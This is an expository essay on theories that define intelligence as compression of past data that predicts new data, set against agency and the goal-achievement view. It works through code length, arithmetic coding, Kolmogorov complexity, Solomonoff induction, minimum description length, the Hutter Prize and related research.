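# Intelligence as compression of past data, and how it differs from agency

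## Code length, prediction and the two definitions

Compression accounts of intelligence define a system as intelligent to the degree that it has found the regularities in past data and stored them in a form that predicts new data. They grew out of information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and out of work in the 1960s by Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov on the shortest programs that reproduce a string of symbols. For decades they interested mostly theorists, but they matter more widely now because the standard way to train a language model also trains a compressor.

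In one version, a system is *intelligent*, relative to a body of data, to the degree that it has compressed past data into a form that predicts later data and can guide action. A body of data is a particular set of observations, such as text, images, game records or sensor readings. This version defines an *agent* as a physical system that processes present data to pursue an objective, which is the outcome or quantity its behaviour is directed at.

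So a system's intelligence depends on what it has retained from the past, while its agency depends on how it uses its current situation. Suppose a program has processed a million chess games and now gives high probability to the move that a strong player will make next. It is fairly intelligent relative to chess records, but it is an agent only if it also uses the current position to choose moves that win.

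Several published definitions come close to one of the two used here. *The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014) describes an algorithm that records events in a memory, uses that memory to make predictions, and corrects it when the predictions are wrong. This report's definition of intelligence is looser, because a system that has stopped learning still counts as intelligent for what it has kept. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) defines an agent as a physical system that can observe, intervene and store internal states. Its memory, computing speed and connection to the world are all finite, so it cannot hold a one-to-one copy of its surroundings and must use a model. That is a reason to expect agents to compress, but the definition leaves out the objective, which is central to most older accounts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) lists several of these accounts, including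 the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an agent is whatever we can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective, and the economic view that an agent is something that chooses policies.

In the two definitions, "physical system" includes a program running on a computer. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "physical" more narrowly, reserving "physical agent" for a goal-directed unit that acts through a body and distinguishing it from a digital agent, whose immediate actions are all digital.

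Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) distinguish intelligence from agency differently in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. They define agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and intelligence as agency plus learning from interaction, monitoring how well that learning works, and changing what one observes and does when it stops working. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but lack intelligence. Under the compression definition, a language model with fixed weights that only assigns probabilities to the next word is intelligent relative to text, but not yet an agent. Under the definition of Hafez and colleagues, it could not be intelligent. Both sides can agree on every fact about the model, so no experiment will settle which verdict is correct.

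### What a definition is for

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a word, while a working definition prescribes a use for a particular project, and a single researcher can propose one. Wang thinks the dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, as whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is good enough for a journal editor deciding whether a paper is in scope, but useless as a research goal. New theories often use old words in new ways, and the common complaint that a new use departs from the dictionary is not a valid objection.

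Wang argues that people who mean different things by "intelligence" will not agree on benchmarks or milestones, and that a single project can fail because its designers based some decisions on one meaning and some on another. Many researchers would still rather build things than define the term, and Wang concedes that physics and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, without anyone defining them first. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) goes further and calls the lack of an agreed definition the key problem of the field and a cause of circular arguments that have held up progress. Hutter compares intelligence with energy and temperature, where a formal definition moved a whole science forward. Wang adds that researchers cannot really avoid the question, because anyone who claims to work on AI shows a working definition in their choice of goals and tests,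 even if they never write it down.

To compare working definitions of intelligence, Wang borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up in 1950 for the concept of probability. First, a definition should be similar to ordinary usage. It has to apply to an average human being, must not exclude animals and machines from the outset, and should leave out a program that merely sorts a list. Second, it should be exact, which rules out defining intelligence through equally vague words such as "thinking" or "mind". Third, it should be fruitful, which for Wang means that it guides design decisions and helps with existing problems. Fourth, it should be simple. These requirements conflict with each other. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) retells Carnap's own example, in which zoologists excluded whales from the concept "fish" and so gave up some similarity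 to everyday speech for a more useful concept. Wang admits that how much weight each requirement deserves is subjective.

Judged this way, the compression definition does well on simplicity and tolerably on similarity. It excludes the sorting program, which has kept nothing from any data. It counts an ordinary file compressor as barely intelligent, which some readers will find absurd. This seems less absurd if intelligence comes in degrees, as Hutter holds.

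Chen tests six definitions of intelligence against Carnap's requirements, including ones based on IQ tests, reward, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen finds that the prediction definition has high explanatory power and is practical to test, but does not explain how a prediction leads to behaviour or benefit. Chen therefore makes the ability to benefit from predictions part of intelligence. The two definitions discussed here place most of that ability under agency instead, though the first still includes the phrase "can guide action", which is easily its vaguest. The rest of that definition is much more exact than is usual in this area, because compression and prediction are both measured in bits.

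### Code length and the alternating source

The alternating source is a hypothetical source that emits a string of As and Bs. Each symbol differs from the one before it with probability 0.9 and repeats it with probability 0.1, so a typical stretch is ABABABBABABA. Someone wants to record 1,000 of its symbols in as few bits as possible and has a *model*, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next symbol.

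An outcome to which the model assigned probability p takes −log2 p bits to encode. An outcome with probability one half takes one bit, one with probability one quarter takes two, and one with probability one takes none. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply while their code lengths add. The total over all symbols is the *code length* of the data under the model.

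A coin-flip model gives A and B probability 0.5 each time. The correct model gives a change of symbol probability 0.9, and an overconfident model gives it 0.99. A sequence of 1,000 symbols will have about 900 changes and 100 repeats.

| Model | Bits spent on changes | Bits spent on repeats | Total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip (0.5) | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| Correct (0.9) | 137 | 332 | 469 | 1.38 |
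| Overconfident (0.99) | 13 | 664 | 677 | 1.60 |

The coin-flip model has the frequencies exactly right, because As and Bs are equally common in the long run. It misses only that each symbol depends on the one before, and using that dependence shortens the code by 531 bits.

The overconfident model shows that a short code requires well-judged probabilities as well as good guesses. Its single best guess is always the same as the correct model's, so both are right about 90% of the time and a test of accuracy cannot distinguish them. But the overconfident model's code is 208 bits longer, because it saves 124 bits on the changes and uses 332 more on the repeats. A model that gave probability 1 to a change would do even worse, since the first repeat would take infinitely many bits.

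*Cross-entropy* is the expected code length, usually stated per symbol. It is 1 bit for the coin-flip model, 0.469 for the correct one and 0.677 for the overconfident one. The correct model's figure is the *entropy* of the source, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the rule perfectly. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no lossless code can have a shorter average length. Any wrong model's cross-entropy is the entropy plus a penalty for its error, which is 0.208 bits per symbol for the overconfident model.

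*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. It equals the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. Lower perplexity means better prediction: the coin-flip model has a perplexity of 2, and the correct model has one of about 1.38. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, calls perplexity the company's primary measure of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a very large body of data. Machine-learning papers tend to use natural logarithms, so their losses must be divided by 0.693 to give bits.

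We know the floor on code length per symbol for the alternating source because we built the source, but nobody knows the floor for real text. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) argues that it must be above zero, because a writer has some freedom in how to continue almost any passage. The paper also reports that the common compressor gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte on Wikipedia text, while methods built on fairly modest language models already need only 0.85.

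### From predictor to compressor and back

A code length such as 469 bits is a sum of logarithms. *Arithmetic coding*, a technique from the 1970s, produces an actual file of about that length. It represents the whole string as a single number between 0 and 1, which it finds by narrowing an interval.

Suppose the string is ABAB and the coder uses the correct model. The first symbol has no predecessor, so A gets the lower half of the interval and B the upper half. The first symbol is A, so the coder keeps 0 to 0.5. After an A, another A has probability 0.1 and gets the lowest tenth of what is left, while B gets the rest. The second symbol is B, which leaves 0.05 to 0.5. After a B, A has probability 0.9 and gets the lower nine tenths, so the third symbol, A, leaves 0.05 to 0.455. The final B leaves 0.0905 to 0.455.

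The width of that last interval, 0.3645, is exactly the probability that the model gave to the string (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The coder then writes just enough binary digits to specify a number inside the interval, so more probable strings, which have wider intervals, need fewer digits. Three digits are enough here, since every binary fraction that starts 0.001 lies between 0.125 and 0.25. If the string had been ABAA, with an unlikely repeat at the end, the interval would have been 0.05 to 0.0905, and the code would have needed six digits.

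To decode, the receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and checks at each step which part holds the number. Three bits is long for four symbols, but the rounding happens only once per message. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) shows that with exact arithmetic the code is less than 2 bits longer than the code length under the model, which is negligible over 1,000 symbols.

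A compressor can be turned into a predictor just as mechanically. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) define the probability of a candidate symbol as 2 to the power of minus n, where n is the number of bits the compressed data grows by when that symbol is appended. If a B adds 0.152 bits and an A adds 3.32, the compressor implicitly gives B probability 0.9 and A probability 0.1. A real program like gzip writes whole bytes, so its implied predictions are crude, but Delétang and colleagues were able to use them to generate new data. They also point out that the loss developers minimise when pretraining language models is the cross-entropy, so a training run is a search for the model that would compress the training text best.

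All of these numbers are for one particular source. On a different source, which repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9, the correct model needs about 3,005 bits for 1,000 symbols, three times what the coin-flip model needs. No compressor can shorten every string, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. Qin and Zhang tested a small language model on a stretch of Wikipedia with each line reversed, and it needed 2.877 bits per byte. When the coder and decoder shared a tool that restored the original order, the figure fell to 0.742. Reversing a line destroys no information, but it made the text much harder for this model to compress. This is why the definition of intelligence includes the phrase "relative to a body of data".

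### The shortest program

So far we have assumed that the receiver already has the model, so we haven't counted its size. This hardly matters for the alternating source, whose rule can be described in one sentence, but it matters a lot for a large neural network. Delétang and colleagues report that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. If the parameters are counted as part of the compressed file, the result is 1,409%, or about fourteen times the original size. Alternatively, the sender and receiver can each train the same model from scratch as the data arrives. They then count only the short training program instead of the parameters, but this method is very slow.

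The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen reference machine. The program contains both the model and the data encoded with it, in whatever mixture is shortest. A million symbols that alternate between A and B have very low complexity, because "print AB 500,000 times" describes them completely. Simple statistical models detect no pattern in the first million digits of pi, but these digits also have low complexity because a short program computes them. Switching to another reference machine changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference is negligible for long data but can dominate the result for short data.

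No compressor can find this shortest program, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If one could, its implied predictions would be those of Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal of prediction. To see why complexity is uncomputable, suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute the complexity of any string. Add a short loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The combined program might be 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the 10,000-bit program cannot exist. Trying all programs from the shortest upward also fails, because some run forever and no general method identifies which. Real compressors therefore give only upper bounds. A file that shrinks to 469 bits has a complexity of at most 469 bits plus the length of the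 decoder, but a shorter program may exist.

Code length gives the compression view a precise measure and an ideal that no machine can reach. Of the view's two main rivals, one defines intelligence as success at reaching goals and the other as efficient learning of new tasks. Researchers still dispute whether predicting many kinds of data makes a system general, whether better prediction means greater capability, and whether intelligence and agency can exist without each other.

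## The view that intelligence is compression that predicts

According to the compression view, a system can act well only if it can predict what will happen, and it can predict only if it has found regularities in past observations. Each regularity lets it describe the data in fewer bits, so the bits saved measure how much regularity it has found. Hutter describes a path from induction to prediction to decision to action, and regards induction and prediction as essentially solved in theory.

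People arrived at this view while working on different problems. Solomonoff wanted a general method for continuing any sequence. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen wanted a rule for choosing between statistical models, and published one in 1978. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out that nobody has to store what they can already predict, and he explained curiosity as a drive towards data that one can learn to compress better. Matt Mahoney, who started a public benchmark for text compressors, uses the example of "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", which sound nearly the same. A program that assigns a much higher probability to "recognize speech" has learned something about English. Programs need that ability both to choose the right words in speech recognition and to give likely phrases short codes in compression.

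The boldest version comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann recount his argument that text is a projection of the world, so a network can predict text very well only by recovering the facts behind it. In his example, a model that reliably predicts the culprit's name at the end of a detective story needs some grasp of the clues, lies and motives in that particular story.

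### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's theory describes the ideal predictor that all these people have in mind. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, introduces it with a coin that may be double-headed, double-tailed or fair. An observer gives each possibility a probability of one third, and the coin then lands heads four times. This rules out the double-tailed coin. A fair coin had a 1 in 16 chance of doing this and a double-headed coin was certain to, so the observer now gives the double-headed coin a probability of 16/17 and the fair coin 1/17. To predict the next toss, the observer averages over both possibilities, weighted by these probabilities, instead of using only the more likely one, and gets a probability of 33/34 for another head.

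Solomonoff induction does the same with a vastly longer list of hypotheses:

1. Take as hypotheses all the sources that a program can describe, including random ones such as the alternating source.
2. Give each source a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description.
3. After each new symbol, multiply every source's weight by the probability that it gave to that symbol, and rescale.
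4. Predict the next symbol with the weighted average of all the sources' predictions.

The starting weight is the probability of producing the description by flipping a coin for each bit. Ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

Solomonoff induction combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. Given 1, 3, 5, 7, most people expect 9. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits, but gives 33 as the next number. Solomonoff induction keeps both hypotheses, but gives nearly all the weight to the odd numbers because they have the shorter description.

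In 1978 Solomonoff proved how fast this predictor learns. Write μ for the true source and K(μ) for its complexity. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability that the next bit is 0 and the true probability, square it, and average over the sequences that μ might produce. The sum of these expected squared errors, over an infinite sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ).

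The proof uses the fact that the mixture contains the true source with weight 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so it gives every string at least that fraction of the string's true probability. Encoding a string with the mixture therefore takes at most K(μ) bits more than encoding it with the true source, however long the string is. Wrong probabilities make the expected code longer, and a general inequality limits the total expected squared error to half that extra length, measured with natural logarithms. K(μ) bits equal K(μ) ln 2 in natural units, so the bound is K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

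If describing the alternating source takes 200 bits, for example, the total expected squared error is at most about 69. An error of 0.1 in the predicted probability adds 0.01 to this total, so on average the predictor can be that far off fewer than 7,000 times in an infinite sequence. When the source has no randomness, a similar bound applies to the errors without squaring them. Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the amounts by which the correct symbols' predicted probabilities fall short of 1 add up to at most K ln 2, which is about 693 for a sequence with a 1,000-bit program.

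These guarantees are strong for a method that assumes so little, but they have conditions, even apart from the fact that nobody can compute the predictor. The description lengths depend on the choice of reference machine. The whole source also has to be computable, while real data often mix a learnable pattern with material that follows no known rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) study such mixed sequences in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. In one example every bit appears twice, as in 00 11 00 00 11, so the first bit of each pair can be anything but the second is fixed. Earlier work had shown that the errors on the fixed bits shrink to zero. However, their bound on the total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, while Solomonoff's grows only in proportion to it. They get a polynomial bound when a classification function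 fixes the bits and its program runs within a set time limit. A complicated pattern mixed with unpredictable data could therefore take far longer to learn than Solomonoff's theorem suggests.

Solomonoff induction is also passive. Legg compares it to predicting the planets, whose paths don't change with anyone's forecast, or the stock market for an investor too small to move prices. It has no objective and takes no actions, so under the definitions used here it is extremely intelligent and not an agent at all. (Hutter's AIXI is the theoretical agent that adds actions and rewards to it.)

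### Paying for the model

Rissanen's *minimum description length* rule is a practical relative of Solomonoff's ideal. It tells us to choose the model M that makes the following total as small as possible for data D:

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data once the receiver has the model. The table applies the rule to 1,000 symbols from the alternating source, allowing 20 bits to state the alternation rule and its probability.

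| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Symbols change with probability 0.9 | 20 | 469 | 489 |
| List of all 1,000 symbols | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The list predicts the recorded symbols perfectly but doesn't compress them, because memorising a symbol only moves the bits needed to describe it from one column to the other. The list also doesn't help predict symbol 1,001.

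Most overfitting is less blatant than this. Suppose a model predicts each symbol from the previous ten and stores a separate probability for each of the 1,024 possible contexts. It would fit chance patterns in this string and so shorten the data column. But a probability estimated from n observations is worth storing to a precision of about half of log2 n bits, or 5 bits when n is 1,000. The model alone would therefore take over 5,000 bits, five times as many as the raw data. With a million symbols, a more elaborate model can save more bits than it takes to store, if the extra structure is real. The rule therefore allows more complex models as the evidence for them grows.

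In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tested how much this principle can do without a large body of training data. They used ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new one. Their system, CompressARC, is a neural network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains for about 20 minutes, only on the puzzle it is solving, and searches for a short program that prints all the known grids. The program also prints a grid in place of the missing answer, which the system uses as its solution. Liao and Gu hope that the shortest program that prints the known grids will also print the correct answer.

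This worked for 20% of the evaluation puzzles. A standard image network trained on the same single puzzle solved 0.75%, while systems built on pretrained language models had already reached 87.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, CompressARC solves about 4%, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize gave the work third place in its 2025 paper awards.

The 20% is impressive for a system trained on almost no data, although people supplied some of the knowledge. Liao and Gu built the network to treat recoloured, rotated and reflected versions of a puzzle alike, and they used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve the design. Their training objective also departs from the strict rule, because it counts the bits for the network's random input and its errors but treats the rest of the program as having a fixed length. It therefore doesn't count the bits needed to describe the 76,000 weights per puzzle.

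### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched a public contest on this principle, the Hutter Prize, in 2006. In the current version, entrants compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, without losing any characters. The contest page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, argues that intelligence is hard to define but file sizes can be measured exactly, and that Wikipedia is a good snapshot of human knowledge, so a program that compresses it better than all earlier ones probably has to be smarter. The score includes the size of the decompressor, which makes this a minimum description length test and means entrants gain nothing by storing Wikipedia text inside the program. Entries must also run in under 10 gigabytes of memory and within about 50 hours. Under the prize's rules, an entry that improves the record by some percentage wins that percentage of a nominal 500,000 euros.

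As of April 2026, the record was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size, or 0.89 bits per character. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix, which improved on the previous record by 1.59% and earned them 7,950 euros. The best result before the enwik9 contest opened was 116.7 million bytes, so entrants had reduced the size by 5% in five years. They now compete for very small savings. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, includes a neural network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

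Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark uses the same file and also counts the decompressor, but it allows far more computing power and pays no prizes. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (2026) reports that, in the benchmark's November 2026 standings, a program called cmix-neif 2.0 had compressed the file to 89.35 megabytes, or 8.9% of its original size. Llama 2 reached the same percentage without counting its parameters.

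The same report describes tufazip, which uses only a neural network and learns as it goes through the file. It comes with a small pretrained starter network of 4.33 megabytes and reaches 105.39 megabytes in total. A larger starter network predicted the text better and cut the compressed text to 99.17 megabytes, but its weights took up more space than it saved. Because of this minimum description length trade-off, the version with better predictions had a larger total size.

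A better score shows that someone found more regularity in enwik9, but it may not be evidence of more intelligence, because some of that regularity belongs to the file and not to human knowledge. For example, the description of *fx2-cmix* lists an updated order of articles among its main changes. Rearranging the articles can save bytes on one old copy of Wikipedia, but that order is useless for any other text.

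The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* makes a different objection, that counting model size in the score excludes the large models behind most recent progress in AI. If an extra terabyte of model saves 0.01 bits per byte, it takes 800 terabytes of text to make up for its size, and the contest uses one gigabyte. The essay concludes that in 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. It proposes that systems should instead predict the edits people make to Wikipedia after the systems are submitted. A system can't memorise text that doesn't exist yet, so its size wouldn't need to count.

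This proposal would change the contest to reward a record that is useful for the future, instead of a short record of the past.

### How much of the past is worth keeping

Queloz and Beckmann write the two aims as separate formulas. We want a model that minimises L(future data | M) + λL(M), where λ is the weight we give to simplicity. We can't measure code length on data that haven't arrived, so we minimise L(past data | M) + λL(M) instead. With λ set to 1, this is Rissanen's rule. The substitution fails when a model exploits coincidences that won't recur. A higher λ gives some protection by increasing the penalty for storing such coincidences in the model.

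Someone with a perfect model of a source may still need to remember some of its past to predict what comes next. For the alternating source, they need only the most recent symbol, which takes one bit to store. A lossless record of the last 1,000 symbols takes about 469 bits, but the other 999 symbols don't improve the prediction and are needed only to reconstruct the sequence.

In *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby proposed measuring *predictive information*, the number of bits that the past of a process carries about its future. For the alternating source, encoding the next symbol takes 1 bit without knowledge of the past, because A and B are equally common, and an average of 0.469 bits with it. The predictive information is the difference, 0.531 bits. Looking further ahead adds nothing, because the past affects later symbols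 only through the next one. A fair coin has the highest entropy possible for a binary source, 1 bit per toss, so its history takes the most bits to record. But it has no predictive information, because past tosses don't help forecast later ones.

The figure of 0.53 bits assumes that we already know the probability of 0.9. If we have to learn it, the past is more useful for prediction, because it also contains information about the source. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby showed that each unknown parameter adds about half of log2 n bits of predictive information after n observations, or about 5 bits after 1,000 symbols. The minimum description length rule uses the same number of bits to store a parameter. The two amounts match because a good model is the part of the past that remains useful indefinitely. If no fixed number of parameters can describe the source, predictive information can grow faster,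 as a power of n. But it always grows more slowly than the data, so the share of the data that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero.

The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Fernando Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, is a method for finding that share when memory is limited. It looks for a summary of the past that minimises

(bits kept about the past) − β × (bits carried about the future).

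The larger β is, the more it favours good prediction over a short memory. On the alternating source, the full bit of memory gives 0.53 bits about the future. If the memory misrecords the last symbol 11% of the time, it holds only half a bit about the past but still gives 0.30 bits about the future, which is more than half of 0.53. No other half-bit memory does better on this source.

James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi looked for the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive power. Their method, set out in *Computational Mechanics* (2001), puts two histories in the same group whenever they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. They call these groups *causal states*. The alternating source has two, "the last symbol was A" and "the last symbol was B", however long the histories are. A fair coin has only one, because past flips don't change the odds.

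Keeping track of this source's two equally common states takes one bit, but the past carries only 0.53 bits of information about the future. A perfect predictor must therefore store more information than it can use. It can't discard the excess, because the 0.53 bits are spread across the whole remembered symbol. Even for this very simple source, code length, required memory and predictive information are different quantities, and "compresses well" could refer to any of them.

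Stephanie Palmer and colleagues looked for this kind of selective memory in salamander retinas. For *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2015), they recorded from ganglion cells, the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain, while showing the retinas a bar that moved like a weight on a damped spring being pushed at random. The bar's current position and velocity contain everything that its past can reveal about its future path. The researchers could therefore calculate the most information a group of cells could carry about the bar's future, for any given amount of information about its past.

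Nearly every cell belonged to some group that came close to the limit. The researchers also found that the groups' signals carry information about their own later activity, and that a downstream neuron could compress this information further. A retina takes tens of milliseconds to respond to light, so an animal that received only an accurate record of the past would always react late.

The limit depends on how much information the cells carry about the past, so cells close to it waste little capacity on useless details, but they may still miss some of what is predictable about the bar. The experiment used only one simple artificial motion, and it measured what the signals contain, not what the salamander does with them. Still, it is good evidence that an evolved system can be selective in the way the information bottleneck prescribes, and that this selection starts in the eye.

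### Does a zip program understand anything?

A zip program compresses a novel without understanding any of it. Critics argue that if compression were intelligence, the program would understand at least a little of the novel.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the zip program does grasp something, though not the novel's subject. It finds repeated strings and identifies which text characters are common. These are real patterns, and they let it make crude predictions about what comes next. Queloz and Beckmann think we should ask which structure a compressor has found, rather than whether it understands.

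Queloz and Beckmann's main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler compressed these records into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have compressed them, by abbreviating the terms Brahe used most. But only Kepler's version predicts where Venus will be next month, because it captures structure in the planets' motion rather than in Brahe's notation. Isaac Newton's laws later compressed more kinds of data together, including the motions of moons and comets, the tides and falling objects on Earth. Queloz and Beckmann count this as deeper understanding.

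In their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of its structure that helps to predict and compress data from it. They see compression as a by-product of having such a model, so they reject the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan that comprehension is compression. They also point out that making a model smaller can make it worse. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives from one operator, the Sheffer stroke, and can derive the whole of propositional logic from a single axiom. This shortens the model, but it lengthens the data by more than it saves, and ordinary statements become so long that nobody would want to reason with them.

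This answers the objection well, but it raises a problem for the compression view. Requiring a compressor to predict later data doesn't by itself distinguish Kepler from the stenographer, whose shorthand would have kept saving bits if Brahe had published another volume in the same notation. We distinguish them by deciding that the relevant data are the positions of planets rather than pages of text. So we can't infer what a system understands from the number of bits it saves until we have specified the body of data, and a single body of data can contain several kinds of structure.

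Sutskever's argument has the same gap. Text reflects the world, but it also reflects grammar, style, clichés and the habits of detective-story writers. A model can reduce its code length by learning any of these. Only a perfect predictor would need to learn them all, and real models are far from perfect. Queloz and Beckmann ask whether language models' compression captures the reality behind the text or only relations among words. They add that grammar is a fairly deep structure, so even a purely linguistic model needn't be shallow.

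### Which compressors make good predictors

In practice, a predictor can be turned into a compressor with almost no loss, but predictors made from compressors perform far worse than language models. Prediction and compression are therefore less interchangeable than the slogan "prediction is compression" suggests. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains why the two directions differ.

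They prove that good predictors correspond to good *monotone* compressors, meaning compressors whose codes keep the alphabetical order of the strings they encode. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out all possible strings in order along the interval from 0 to 1. If a predictor's expected code length for a whole string is within δ bits of the best possible, it yields a monotone compressor within δ + 2 bits of the best possible. Conversely, a monotone compressor within δ bits yields a predictor within δ bits. All the algorithms involved must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the data.

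To turn a compressor into a predictor, Mazor and colleagues start by feeding random bits to the decompressor. A particular code of n bits has probability 2^−n, so strings with shorter codes appear more often. This gives every complete string a suitable probability, but a predictor works one symbol at a time. To find the probability that B follows A, it has to add up the probabilities of all complete strings that begin with AB, and there can be exponentially many of them.

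A monotone compressor preserves the order of strings, which makes the sum easy because all strings with the same beginning occupy one unbroken stretch of codes. The algorithm finds the two ends of the stretch by repeated halving, and the distance between them is the probability of that beginning. In the earlier example of arithmetic coding, strings that begin with A occupied the interval from 0 to 0.5, and strings that begin with AB occupied 0.05 to 0.5. The second interval is nine tenths as wide as the first, so B follows A with probability 0.9. A compressor that ignores order may scatter these codes, and then the algorithm can't use this shortcut.

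Almost certainly, no cleverer method can do without the order. Mazor and colleagues prove that none exists if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist. Most experts believe they do, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

The proof uses a source that picks n random bits as a seed and stretches them with a known algorithm into 2n bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. The source outputs the 2n bits, followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decompressor can regenerate the rest from it. The compressor therefore needs exactly n bits, which is the entropy of the source and so the best possible result. A predictor has to start at the beginning, with the 2n bits that look random. For large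 n, every efficient predictor needs at least about n bits more than the compressor. If the source put the seed first, this difficulty would disappear, because a predictor could read the seed and then calculate the rest.

If one-way functions don't exist, any efficient compressor yields a predictor that is about as good. So compression and prediction would be equivalent in general only if most of cryptography failed.

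The paper also identifies a weakness in the method of Delétang and colleagues, which infers each symbol's probability from how much the compressed data grows. Suppose a source emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Compressed files grow by whole numbers of bits, so the implied weights are powers of two and can't match these probabilities. The error recurs at every symbol, so the total grows with the length of the text. The construction for monotone compressors works on complete strings, so its error occurs only once.

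This doesn't fully explain why gzip predicts English so poorly. Gzip needs about three times as many bits per byte as methods based on language models, so even a perfect conversion would give a mediocre predictor. Ordinary text is also unlikely to resemble a source that hides its own seed at the end. The theorem matters more for the definition of intelligence. That source has an unbeatable compressor, but the compressor's output is almost useless for predicting the data in order and in a reasonable time. The definition therefore has to require a form that predicts, because compressing past data as far as possible is not enough.

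## The view that intelligence is success at reaching goals

On a rival view, only agents can be intelligent, and their intelligence is how well they reach their goals. On this view, a compressor that predicts well but does nothing with its predictions isn't intelligent.

### Achieving goals in the world

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help people reach their goals, such as physical strength or money. Two climbers who choose the same route for the same reasons are equally intelligent in that respect, even if only one is fit enough to reach the top.

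McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of different kinds and degrees. He won't say yes or no to whether a machine is intelligent, because he regards intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers know how to build. He also doesn't think success alone shows that a machine is intelligent. Chess programs already played at grandmaster level, but he thought they did it by substituting large amounts of computation for understanding.

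The best-known defender of this view today is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of what it does. Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, described knowledge as something a system can combine flexibly to reach whatever goals it has. A hungry robot, for instance, might combine its ability to recognise bagels with its knowledge of how to move. In a later essay, *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton adopts McCarthy's definition and tries to explain what having a goal means. He counts a system as having a goal if an observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat therefore has a goal for the homeowner but not for the person repairing it. (Whether an objective can depend on the observer in this way is a question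 about agency.)

In a talk, Sutton (2023) replaced "computational" with "domain-independent", making intelligence the part of goal-reaching ability that carries over from one subject to another. He also contrasted intelligence with mimicking people, which is his main complaint about language models.

He set out that complaint in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). When Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because it "doesn't change the world". The tokens arrive whatever the model predicts. He also denied that these models have a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the results of different actions. In his view they predict what a person would say. Patel objected that a language model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered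 that the model won't learn anything when the user replies differently.

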